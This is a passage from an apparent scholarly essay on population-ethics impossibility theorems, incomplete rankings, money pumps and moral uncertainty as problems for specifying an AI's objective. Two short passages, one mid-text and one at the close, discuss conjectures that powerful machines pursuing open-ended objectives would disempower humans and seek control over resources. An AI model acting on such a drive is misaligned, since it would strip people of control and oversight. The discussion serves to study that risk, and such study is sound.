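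Even if Temkin and Rachels are right about value, a cyclic ranking can't serve as an objective. Suppose the original million people are slightly better off in A+ than in A, so that A+ is better than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. No objective function can represent this ranking, because A would have to score higher than itself. An instruction to choose an option that no other option beats would rule out all three.

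A program could compare the options two at a time and keep the winner, but the result would depend on the order. If it starts with A and A+, it keeps A+ and ends with B. If it starts with A+ and B, it keeps B and ends with A. If it starts with A and B, it ends with A+. Someone who controls the order can therefore obtain any of the three, and could also charge for a series of swaps that ends where it began. A developer could add a rule for breaking cycles, but the verdicts in hard cases would then depend on that rule, which would need its own defence. Giving up transitivity while still forbidding cycles doesn't help either, because the Additive Impossibility Result needs only the assumption that improvements don't go in a circle.

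### Choosing between gambles

We rarely know which population a choice will lead to. A climate policy, for instance, makes some future populations more likely and others less so. This uncertainty might seem to offer a way out, because Arrhenius's conditions compare populations, not gambles over populations, and so can't contradict each other about gambles.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2020) show in *Population Ethics under Risk* that adding one principle, state-wise dominance, brings the contradiction back. Under this principle, a gamble is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however things turn out, and better if its result is also better in some case that has a chance of happening. They apply the principle to a simple theorem with three conditions: Egalitarian Dominance, Quantity and Quality. Quantity requires that for any population of equally good lives, some larger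 population at a slightly lower positive level is at least as good. Quality requires that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.

Suppose a million excellent lives are enough for Quality, and consider a series of gambles on a coin toss. W can be any population.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | 1 million people at level 100 |
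| 2 | W | A larger population at level 99 |
| 3 to 99 | W | Ever larger populations at levels 98 to 2 |
| 100 | W | A vast population at level 1 |
| 101 | W | The same number of people at level 2 |

All the gambles have the same result if the coin lands heads, so state-wise dominance ranks them by their results on tails. Quantity implies that each gamble up to the hundredth is at least as good as the one before. Egalitarian Dominance implies that gamble 101 is better than gamble 100, and so better than gamble 1. But Quality implies that gamble 1 is at least as good as gamble 101. Arrhenius and Stefánsson point out that the same method extends the other theorems to gambles.

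Some people will reject dominance because a gamble can be fairer than a certain result, for instance by giving more people a chance to exist. Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that other things are then not equal. They also prove a version without dominance, which assumes that slightly lowering the chance of an excellent population makes a gamble no worse if the dull population that would otherwise exist becomes large enough. Repeating this trade eventually conflicts with the idea that one should give up only so much of the chance of excellent lives.

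Uncertainty also makes familiar theories worse. Suppose a planner can either guarantee that a million people live at level 100 or take a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance that a million people live at level −100 and a 0.1 per cent chance that 200 billion people live at level 1. The expected total is 100.1 million for the gamble and 100 million for the safe option, so a planner who maximises expected total welfare takes the gamble and will almost certainly cause terrible suffering. A planner who maximises expected average welfare would give up the safe option for a 99.9 per cent chance that everyone lives at level 1 and a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone lives at level 100,000. As Arrhenius and Stefánsson note, the second result disappears if there is a limit to how good a life can be.

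Lexical views also face a problem under uncertainty. Thornley has proved a version of Arrhenius's theorem that applies to gambles and doesn't assume fine-grained welfare. Losing all of one's autonomy may not be a slight loss, but a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ increase in the risk of losing it is surely slight. The revised version of Non-Elitism requires only that some tiny increase in one person's risk of such a loss makes things no worse if enough worse-off people gain, whatever risk the person already faces. Repeating the exchange 10¹⁰⁰ times turns the risk into a certainty. By transitivity, enough small gains in pleasure then make up for the loss of autonomy, and the original proof works again.

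To resist this, a lexical view has to treat one person's extra risk of one in 10¹⁰⁰ as more important than any gain in simple pleasures for any number of others. That risk is far smaller than the chance that two people, each picking an atom at random from the observable universe, would pick the same one. A defender could ignore such tiny probabilities, but that has drawbacks too.

### A thousand good swaps

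Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a slightly lower chance of working and a prize ten times as large, and then offers another such swap, and another. In their version each swap lowers the chance by 0.1 per cent. With steps of 1 per cent, the offers look like this:

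| Swaps accepted | Chance that the ticket works | Years of happy life if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 100 | About 37% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | About 0.7% | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | About 0.004% | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Each swap seems worth making, yet anyone who makes all of them gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of gambles has one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any guaranteed benefit for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. A timid theory implies that in some cases no larger prize, however big, can make up for a slight fall in the chance of winning. On a theory that is neither, "better than" is not transitive, because every swap can be an improvement even though the last ticket is not better than the first.

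The prize could also be a number of lives saved or of good lives created. Ranking gambles by expected utility is timid if utility has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. A planner who maximises expected total welfare is therefore reckless. Anyone who writes a utility function for an unlimited range of prizes chooses between recklessness and timidity, whether or not they realise it.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has odd consequences. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very close to the limit. One coin toss gives you those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On a theory with such a limit, the first toss can be better because its misery is one second shorter. Cowen's objection to a ceiling on the value of welfare also applies to this limit. If enough good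 lives existed long ago in distant galaxies, even lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly improve the world.

Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is another way to be timid. Beckstead and Thomas work out a version that uses very unlikely outcomes only to break ties. It implies that creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it.

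They also give a more general argument, which starts with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change it so that it saves 10,000 if it pays out, except that in 1 per cent of those cases a fault reduces the number to 999. This is clearly an improvement. We can then raise the usual number to 100,000 and lower the number after a fault to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and otherwise saves nobody. By transitivity, this final raffle is better than the original. A theory that is timid about this small fall in probability implies that it is not better, and so that at least one of the changes is not an improvement.

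Recklessness has another flaw besides its verdict on the devil's offers. On a reckless theory, for any given benefit, there is a prize so large that a one-half chance of it is better than the benefit for certain. There is also a second prize so large that a one-quarter chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, and so on without end. A gamble that combines all these chances is better than every result it could have, so whatever you won, you would prefer to give it back and gamble again.

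I expect most people would find at least one of these verdicts tolerable, but the verdicts show that the difficulty extends beyond population ethics. The dying person's choice affects nobody else, yet any complete ranking of the gambles must still be reckless or timid. Leaving some of the tickets unranked doesn't help, because a theory is timid if it fails to rank the larger prize as better.

### Infinitely many people

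All the theorems so far concern finite populations. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many people, and then even two modest principles conflict. One is that a change makes the world better if it benefits someone and harms nobody. The other is that how good the world is doesn't depend on who has which level of welfare.

Worlds 1 and 2 contain the same people, each numbered with a different integer. In world 1, everyone with a positive number is at level 100 and everyone else is at level 1. World 2 is the same except that person 0 is also at level 100.

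| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | … |
| World 2 | … | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | … |

World 2 is better for person 0 and worse for nobody, so it should be better overall. But giving each person in world 1 the level of the person numbered one higher produces world 2. The two worlds therefore differ only in who has which level, so by impartiality they are equally good. This contradiction comes from comparing just two worlds, so it doesn't depend on transitivity or completeness.

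The usual response is to weaken impartiality so that it covers only swaps among a finite number of people. Complete rankings that satisfy both principles then exist. However, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function can represent such a ranking, by an argument much like the one about safety and comfort. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly. Its existence depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians prove that an object exists without saying which object it is. So although a complete ranking of infinite populations can satisfy both principles, nobody could write it into a specification.

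If a ranking is reckless, it is hard for a developer to justify leaving infinite worlds out of the specification on the grounds that they are unlikely to matter. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a tiny chance of a large enough finite benefit is better than a smaller benefit for certain, the same chance of an infinite benefit must be better still. Any probability above zero of infinitely many good lives would then outweigh the certainty of any finite number.

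## Does leaving the ranking incomplete avoid the problem?

Arrhenius's theorem covers even rankings that leave some pairs of populations unranked, because most of its conditions require one population to be at least as good as another. A later paper, *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (Arrhenius 2021), notes that anyone who appeals to these gaps has to reject such conditions and can keep only weaker versions of them. Gaps therefore help only people who will accept "not worse than" in place of "at least as good as".

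### At least two gaps

Eckersley argues that this drawback is worth accepting in machines that make high-stakes decisions, such as systems that allocate medical care, assess defendants or control weapons. He concedes that today's systems make only small changes to the world, but thinks the same conflicts already arise when a hospital weighs length of life against quality of life. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't remove these conflicts if the learned objective still ranks every outcome, because the supervisors' own judgments conflict. When a supervisor can't say which of two outcomes is better, existing methods treat the answer as uninformative or as a near tie. Eckersley wants a third interpretation, that the person is torn between objectives that can't be traded off.

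He also proves how many gaps a cycle requires. Take four worlds like those in Thomas's proof of the Repugnant Conclusion, with every condition in its "at least as good" form:

| World | Population | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at level 100 | At least as good as world 4 (Quality) |
| 2 | 1 million at 101, 999 million at 1 | At least as good as world 1 (Dominance Addition) |
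| 3 | 1 billion at 2 | At least as good as world 2 (Inequality Aversion) |
| 4 | 1 billion at 3 | Better than world 3 (Egalitarian Dominance) |

If we leave only worlds 1 and 4 unranked, the other three requirements still hold, so by transitivity world 4 is better than world 1. The pair is ranked after all, and Quality is false. If we instead leave only worlds 1 and 2 unranked, world 1 is at least as good as world 4, which is better than world 3, which is at least as good as world 2. World 1 is then better than world 2, and Dominance Addition is false. The same happens with any single gap, because the other three comparisons together rank the remaining pair.

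We can avoid the problem by leaving world 1 incomparable with worlds 2 and 4 and keeping the order of the other three. World 1 must then be incomparable with world 3 as well, since ranking that pair either way would also rank world 1 against world 2 or world 4. Dominance Addition and Quality then hold only in the sense that the ranking never reverses the orderings they require.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines whose objectives are open-ended and certain would nearly always try to disempower everyone else, while machines with uncertain objectives would disempower only people who threatened a wide range of those objectives. He compares the first kind to totalitarian movements but proves neither claim. The second claim is doubtful because control over resources could help a machine achieve each of its possible objectives.

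### A range of critical levels

In the 1990s Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed a ranking with gaps of this kind. Their earlier critical-level theory ranks populations by the sum of (u − c) for a single critical level c. A critical-range view uses many values of c and ranks one population at least as high as another only if its score is at least as high for every value in the range. The difference between two scores changes at a constant rate as c changes, so it is enough to check the two ends. With a range from 0 to 5:

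| Population | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 5 | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 950 | |
| The same ten, and one at 3 | 1,003 | 948 | Incomparable |
| The same ten, and one at −50 | 950 | 895 | Worse |
| 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | −2,000 | Incomparable |
| 1,000 people at 6 | 6,000 | 1,000 | Better |

This view avoids Arrhenius's theorem with as few gaps in the ranking as Eckersley's result allows. The value of c does not affect comparisons between populations of the same size, so Egalitarian Dominance, Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority all hold in full. Only Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition have to be weakened to "not worse than". The weakened list of conditions is therefore consistent.

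The view also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion for lives at levels up to 5. But it does so by leaving some worlds unranked that many people want ranked. It doesn't imply that ten excellent lives are better than a thousand at level 3, or that ten people at −100 make a worse world than 1,051 people at level 4. In the second case, the worlds score −1,000 and 4,204 if the critical level is 0, but −1,050 and −1,051 if it is 5. The critical-level theory ranked the world of suffering higher. Leaving the two incomparable is an improvement, but anyone who rejected that ranking will probably also reject the claim that a world of terrible suffering is no worse than one where everybody has a life worth living.

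The last row shows that the view still ranks enough people at level 6 above any number of excellent lives. Raising the top of the range to 50 would prevent this, but then adding a trillion people at level 49 would no longer count as an improvement.

### Greedy neutrality

These gaps also affect verdicts about people who exist anyway. John Broome began with the intuition that adding a person is often neutral, across a range of welfare levels. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) illustrates Broome's main objection with a three-person example in which welfare levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range.

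| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | Does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Moving from A to C harms Eve and adds Cain at a neutral level. A bad change and a neutral change should together make things worse. But C is better than B, because Cain gains more than Eve loses. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, and adding Cain at level 1 would not be neutral. So A is not better than C. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because the neutral addition cancels the harm to Eve.

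The harm can be much larger. Suppose ten people fall from level 100 to level 50 while 200 new people come to exist at level 3. With a range from 0 to 5, the score rises from 1,000 to 1,100 at the bottom of the range and falls from 950 to 50 at the top. Because the score rises at one end, the change does not count as worse, even though it halves the welfare of everyone already alive. John Broome's *Weighing Lives* argues that greedy neutrality could cancel out our moral assessments of any environmental or social policy that changes the population.

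Broome replaced the neutral range with a single neutral level whose exact position is vague. Rabinowicz defends the range and accepts the greed. On his account, two worlds are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either. Someone may reasonably be glad that Cain exists and so accept a small loss to Eve in return. This answer is fair for a loss of one point, but much less convincing when everyone loses half their welfare.

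Broome also objects that these gaps lack an explanation. In standard cases of incomparability, different values conflict, as when Sartre's student must choose between his family and his country. But adding a person seems to involve only more or less of a single value.

### Parfit's appeal to imprecision

Parfit's last proposal describes a conflict that could explain the gaps in the ranking. He wrote that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that it would be absurd to call them precisely equal. He called them "imprecisely equally great", which amounts to incomparability. This relation is not transitive. Einstein could be imprecisely equal to Mozart, and Mozart to the physicist Niels Bohr, even if Einstein was greater than Bohr.

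Parfit applied this to the mere addition paradox. In his version, the best-off people in A+ are at level 101 and the others at 95, while everyone in B is at 99. B has more welfare and more equality, but the best things in the best lives are slightly worse. Parfit suggested that because these values conflict, B is only imprecisely as good as A+. The steps from A to Z then no longer rule out A being better than Z, whereas the range from 0 to 5 does rule it out. Parfit admitted that it is implausible for such a slight loss of quality to have this effect, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe.

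Arrhenius replies that the conflict may not exist. In the move from A+ to B, the worse-off people rise from 95 to 99, and they may gain the same fine things that the others lose. Or everyone might have the best things in both worlds, and B might only spread the pains more evenly.

A life barely worth living can also contain the best things. It could consist of sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. Parfit called a world of such lives Roller-Coaster Z and set aside the questions it raised. If quality and quantity don't conflict in the steps from A to Roller-Coaster Z, imprecision can't block the argument that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A. A world of muzak and potatoes with the same number of people, all slightly better off than those in Roller-Coaster Z, is better still by Egalitarian Dominance.

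Arrhenius's last reply uses Non-Elitism, the principle that one person's slight loss leaves things at least as good if enough worse-off people gain at least as much. Even if one such gain leaves the two worlds incomparable, a million or a trillion should be enough to make the world with the gains at least as good. Parfit could insist that no number is enough, but he would then need something like Carlson's gap between higher and lower goods.

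### Acting on a partial ordering

A planner with an incomplete ranking must still choose. The usual rule is to take any option that no other available option beats. In the cycle of four worlds, world 4 beats worlds 2 and 3, but nothing beats world 1 or world 4, so the planner may choose either. The ranking therefore permits choosing a world of a billion dull lives when a world of excellent ones is available. Permitting this choice is milder than requiring it, but a planner who picks between the two at random will bring about the dull world half the time.

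When the ranking doesn't compare two options, Eckersley suggests responses such as doing nothing, asking a human or looking for a clearly better option, but considers none of them ideal. If a fixed rule settles every such case consistently, the planner's choices will match those of some complete ranking, including its unwelcome verdicts.

Another worry is that gaps can lead a planner to lose something for nothing. In plan A, ten people live at level 100. In plan B, a hundred more live alongside them at level 3. In plan A−, only the ten live, at level 99. With a range from 0 to 5, A is better than A−, but B is incomparable with both. A planner who intends to carry out A may accept an offer to switch to B, since B is not worse, and may then switch from B to A− for the same reason. Ten people end up at 99 when they could have been at 100. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this example of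 a money pump, a series of trades in which the trader loses something they could have kept.

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule that blocks it, under which the planner never chooses an option worse than one they turned down earlier. A planner who has given up A must therefore refuse A− and keep B. Refusing doesn't go against any preference, because A− isn't better than B. The rule could cause trouble only if every remaining option were worse than something the planner had turned down. A planner with transitive preferences who knows which offers are coming and can predict their own choices would never get into that position.

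In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) objects that a planner who follows the rule commits the sunk-cost fallacy. At the second offer, A is no longer available, so it shouldn't affect the choice between B and A−. He thinks the planner should avoid the pump by refusing the first offer, which can't lead to anything better than A and might lead to something worse. But he shows that a longer series of offers exploits this caution. Let A−− be the ten people at 98, and let B− be B with the original ten at 99.

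| Offer | If the planner accepts | If the planner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | A |

The planner reasons backwards from offer 4, where A and B− are incomparable, so it might choose either. At offer 3, the cautious choice is therefore B, because refusing might lead to B− and can't lead to anything better than B. Refusing offer 2 would then lead to B, which is incomparable with A−−, so again the planner might choose either. At offer 1, the cautious choice is A−, because refusing might lead to A−−. The planner therefore accepts A− at once, although refusing all four offers would have kept A.

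The history-dependent rule blocks this pump too. A planner who has refused B can't accept B− at offer 4, and so keeps A. Whether a person ought to follow such a rule is debatable, but a developer could build it into a machine that records its choices.

However, the rule might gradually fill the gaps in the ranking. A planner who has swapped A for B must refuse A−, as if B were better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines this worry for a similar rule and proves that no gaps close unless new options appear, even when an agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead. It also proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far this gap-filling can go. Rankings can therefore stay incomplete through repeated choices. But two planners with the same values and the same remaining options may have to choose differently because of what each turned down before.

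### Lives that can't be compared

Gaps can also occur within one person's welfare. Being an artist may be neither better nor worse for someone than being a banker, and a small bonus in either job may not change that. Suppose this is true of both Ann and Bob:

| Outcome | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artist | Artist with a bonus |
| 2 | Banker with a bonus | Artist |
| 3 | Banker | Banker with a bonus |
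| 4 | Artist with a bonus | Banker |

Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 for Bob and not worse for Ann. Outcome 2 is better than outcome 3 for Ann and not worse for Bob. In the same way, outcome 3 is better than outcome 4 for one of them and not worse for the other, and so is outcome 4 compared with outcome 1. This creates a cycle under the seemingly obvious principle that an outcome is better if it is better for one person and not worse for the other. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that incomplete preferences can lead to cycles even under a weak version of this principle, which applies when all but one person prefer an outcome and the remaining person doesn't prefer the alternative.

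Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, conclude that such principles must require an outcome to be at least as good for everyone, and not merely not worse. Their own argument against incomparability satisfies this requirement. It uses gambles, and it applies to critical ranges as well as to careers. A coin toss decides whether Cara and Dan will exist, and everyone else fares the same whatever happens:

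| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Cara exists, at level 3 | Only Dan exists, at level 3 |
| 2 | Cara exists at level 4 and Dan at level 3 | Neither exists |

The principle called Personal Good implies that one gamble is better than another if each person has the same chance of existing under both, and the first gives someone better prospects and nobody worse ones. Cara and Dan each have an even chance of existing under either gamble, and Cara's life would be better under gamble 2, so gamble 2 is better.

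Under their other principle, Negative Dominance, a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other. With a critical range from 0 to 5, a world with one extra person, at level 3, is incomparable with a world that has no extra people and with a world that has two, at levels 3 and 4. No outcome of gamble 2 is at least as good as any outcome of gamble 1, so gamble 2 is not better, and the two principles contradict each other.

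Similar cases arise for nearly any source of incomparability, including trade-offs between total welfare and equality. Tarsney and colleagues present the result as an argument for completeness, but they also consider which principle a defender of gaps could give up. Egalitarians already have reason to reject Personal Good, since it ignores how unequal the results of a gamble will be. One might also doubt that a mere chance of a better life benefits anyone, but neither objection has much to do with incomparability.

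Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to reject Negative Dominance. The world with both people is better than a world with one of them if the critical level is below 4, and the world with neither is better if it is above 3. Every level in the range is below 4 or above 3, so gamble 2 always has an outcome better than those of gamble 1, even though the range doesn't determine which. They suggest replacing Negative Dominance with a principle that requires only this, and they conjecture that it is consistent with Personal Good when there are finitely many possible outcomes. When there are infinitely many, Personal Good and the original Negative Dominance conflict even for a total utilitarian whose ranking has no gaps, so at least one of them is not true in general.

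The argument therefore rules out some ways of handling incomparability but doesn't refute it. Lederman and Jeremy Goodman have since argued in *Pareto for the People* (2025) that some outcomes really are incomparable, even if everyone's welfare is fully comparable and the number of people is fixed.

Replacing Negative Dominance in this way suits people who see a gap as indecision between complete rankings. But of the critical levels from 0 to 5, 0 implies the Repugnant Conclusion and every higher level implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If one of these rankings is correct, it implies an unwelcome verdict, and the gap is only indecision about which verdict that is.

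## Does uncertainty between moral theories avoid the problem?

A critical range leaves two populations unranked when the critical levels in it rank them differently. A planner who thinks one of those levels is correct, but doesn't know which, faces what philosophers call moral uncertainty. The planner could instead give each level a probability and combine the resulting rankings. The same method can combine the total view, the average view and any other theory the planner takes seriously.

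The best-known way to combine theories is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. If the planner gives theory i the probability pᵢ, and that theory gives option A the score cᵢ(A), then

E(A) = p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + … + pₙcₙ(A),

and the planner chooses the option with the highest E. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, defends the rule by analogy with other kinds of uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether the 1,000th digit of π is a 7 should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, although the answer could not have been otherwise. The book sees no reason to treat moral truths differently.

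One of its examples shows why stakes matter. Susan has three options and thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters and that it doesn't. The first option is right if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter but extremely wrong if it does, and the second is the reverse. The third seems the sensible choice, although both theories reject it as slightly wrong.

### How the total view takes over

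*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that when populations are large enough, this rule ranks options as the total view or a critical-level view does, however improbable the planner thinks that view is. In the following example, the planner gives the average view a probability of 99 per cent and the total view 1 per cent. Both theories score worlds in points of welfare, so they agree about worlds with only one person.

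| Option | Total view (1%) | Average view (99%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 109 |
| 5,000 people at 1 | 5,000 | 1 | About 51 |
| 20,000 people at 1 | 20,000 | 1 | About 201 |

On the average view, the dull worlds are 99 points worse whatever their size. On the total view, they improve with each extra person, and the dull world ranks higher once it has more than 10,801 people. If the total view had a probability of only one in a million, the dull world would need about 99 million people to rank higher.

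With the same probabilities, adding one person at level 10 to a population at level 100 makes things worse if the population has fewer than 890 people and better if it has more, because one person hardly changes the average of a large population. Greaves and Ord point out that variable-value theories are designed to produce the opposite pattern.

They also give estimates for a realistic choice, in which the present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to lower the risk of imminent human extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people each century, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. The planner should then make the sacrifice even if the total view is only a little over 1 per cent as probable as its rival.

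A planner who divides probability among several critical-level theories, including the total view, ranks populations as a single theory would if its critical level were the average of theirs, weighted by probability. Spreading probability evenly over levels from 0 to 5, for example, gives the same ranking as a critical level of 2.5. That ranking places 1,951 people at level 3 above ten at level 100, and adding one person at −50 above adding a hundred people at level 1. The critical range left both pairs unranked, so introducing probabilities adds unwelcome verdicts.

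A theory could avoid being outweighed only if the badness it assigned to larger populations also grew without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory outside the critical-level family meets this condition. One candidate is anti-natalism, the view that creating people is bad. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), each birth is as bad under anti-natalism as it is good under the total view. A planner who found such a theory more probable than the total view would rank a large enough happy population below an empty world.

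Greaves and Ord agree that a minute probability that burning cats for fun is very good shouldn't decide anything. They compare such cases to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an unlimited reward in exchange for your wallet. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can let a very improbable theory decide what to do if its stakes are high enough, just as maximizing expected total welfare can let a very improbable outcome decide. Greaves and Ord suggest changing the rule only for extremely low probabilities and extremely high stakes, since people rightly insure their homes against unlikely fires.

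However, they also think that an honest inquirer should probably give the total view and its relatives a probability of at least 1 per cent. Ignoring minute probabilities would not exclude one that large, so the 20,000 dull lives would still rank ahead of the ten excellent ones. Avoiding this result in every case requires a limit on the stakes or a different rule.

### Putting theories on one scale

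The figure of 10,801 people assumes that the two theories' scores are scaled to match in worlds with one person. They could instead be scaled to match in worlds with a million people, where giving everyone one more point of welfare raises the total by a million and the average by one. The average view's scores would then count a million times as much, and the dull world would need about 9.8 billion people to rank higher. Neither theory determines which scale is right. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons make no sense, in which case the formula gives no answer.

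In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a general method for giving equally probable theories "equal say". They rescale each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The average covers all the options the planner might face, weighted by how likely the planner initially was to face them.

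A simpler method would equalise the distance between each theory's best and worst options, but this gives too much weight to theories that sort nearly everything into two classes. In the paper's example, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family.

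Variance normalisation can greatly change the verdict on a particular choice. If the total view's scores have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of a billion, and the average view's scores have one of 10, the method multiplies the average view's scores by 100 million. The dull world then needs about 980 billion people to be ranked higher. Greaves and Ord accept that it is an open question whether the total view would prevail in realistic choices under methods of this kind. But once the scales are fixed, a large enough dull population will outweigh any given number of excellent lives.

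The planner could prevent this by rescaling the theories separately for each choice, but this can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, with theories in place of voters. When there are only two options, equalising the variance makes every theory's preference equally strong, so the option favoured by theories with more total probability wins. For example, the planner might give 40 per cent probability to a theory that ranks three options C, B, A, 30 per cent to one that ranks them A, C, B, and 30 per cent to one that ranks them B, A, C. B then beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40.

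### Favourite theories and moral parliaments

A planner can avoid comparing stakes by following "my favourite theory", acting on whichever theory is most probable. In the example where the average view has a probability of 99 per cent, this planner chooses the ten excellent lives however large the dull population is. But the planner also accepts the average view's other verdicts, such as preferring to add one person at −50 rather than twenty at 50.

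The rule's verdict also depends on how one counts theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone who has 10 per cent credence in egoism and 9 per cent in each of ten versions of utilitarianism. Egoism is the favourite, so the rule may require this person to do something they are 90 per cent sure is wrong.

Newberry and Ord prefer a moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) had sketched as a metaphor. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. Under the voting rule they favour, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. With 99 delegates for the average view and one for the total view, the option of ten excellent lives wins 99 per cent of the time unless the delegates make a deal. Since even a single delegate might win, the majority has a reason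 to bargain. It might offer its votes on extinction, the issue that matters most on the total view, in return for support on other issues.

Bargaining helps most when the theories share a second choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism and wants to give away her savings. She should fund a fertility programme according to the first theory and contraception according to the second. If she divides the money equally, the two programmes cancel out. Malaria nets are better than nothing on both theories, so representatives of the two would agree to spend everything on nets. Whether bargaining is better overall remains unsettled. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt found in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that their bargaining model had many of the advantages they hoped for, but so did expected choiceworthiness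 when they put the theories on a common scale by a method like variance normalisation.

### Why the theorems still apply

The impossibility theorems restrict the final ranking, whether it comes from one theory or a weighted sum of several. Expected choiceworthiness gives every option a number, so it produces a complete ordering, and "my favourite theory" adopts the ordering of one theory. Eckersley makes the same point about parliaments and other ways of trading off theories. A vote decided by chance is different because it produces a lottery rather than a ranking, but it can still carry out any unwelcome verdict that some delegates support.

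A planner could also keep the probabilities and not combine them into one ranking. Eckersley proves a limit on this option, which is easiest to see in the original cycle of A, B and C. Three of the possible rankings each break one principle, and they happen to be the same three as in the example of the planner who rescales for each choice:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Principle it breaks |
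|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 40% | A vast world of dull lives is not better than a world of excellent ones |
| A, C, B | 30% | Mere Addition |
| B, A, C | 30% | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |

The planner's probabilities that each of the three principles fails add up to at least 100 per cent, because every complete ordering breaks at least one principle. The sum is higher if the planner gives any probability to an ordering that breaks more than one. So at least one principle must have a probability of failing of one third or more.

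The same argument applies to a cycle of n steps. Let vᵢ be the probability that the correct ordering breaks step i. Every complete ordering breaks at least one step, so v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ 1, and at least one of the probabilities is 1/n or more. The chain of five worlds in Arrhenius's theorem has five steps, counting the one that leads back to the start, so at least one step has at least a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. This is the probabilistic counterpart of Eckersley's result that a partial ordering needs at least two gaps.

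The bound allows a planner to think each principle is probably true, but not to act on all of them when they conflict. Choosing the more probable verdict for each pair in the table ranks B above A, C above B, and A above C, which is the same cycle as before.

### Does uncertainty make powerful machines safer?

Eckersley suggests that a machine could choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best, or act only when one option is ahead by some margin and otherwise ask for supervision. A machine that chose at random would sometimes violate the principles, but he argues that it would not systematically favour some objectives over others and would behave more like a wise and cautious person. That comparison is too favourable, because a cautious person wouldn't decide at random whether to create terrible lives.

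Eckersley conjectured, without proof, that powerful machines that are certain of their open-ended objectives would nearly always disempower others, and that machines that are uncertain of their objectives seldom would. He reasoned that other agents will probably get in the way of any very specific goal, so a machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to remove them.

The formula for expected choiceworthiness gives a reason to doubt the second conjecture. If the probabilities stay fixed, E is a single objective, and a machine that maximises it acts exactly like one that is certain E is correct. When E is open-ended, the first conjecture therefore implies that this machine would usually disempower others too, even though its designers gave it many theories. Any extra safety would have to come from how the machine handles its uncertainty, for example by continuing to learn from people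 or refusing to act without broad agreement among the theories.

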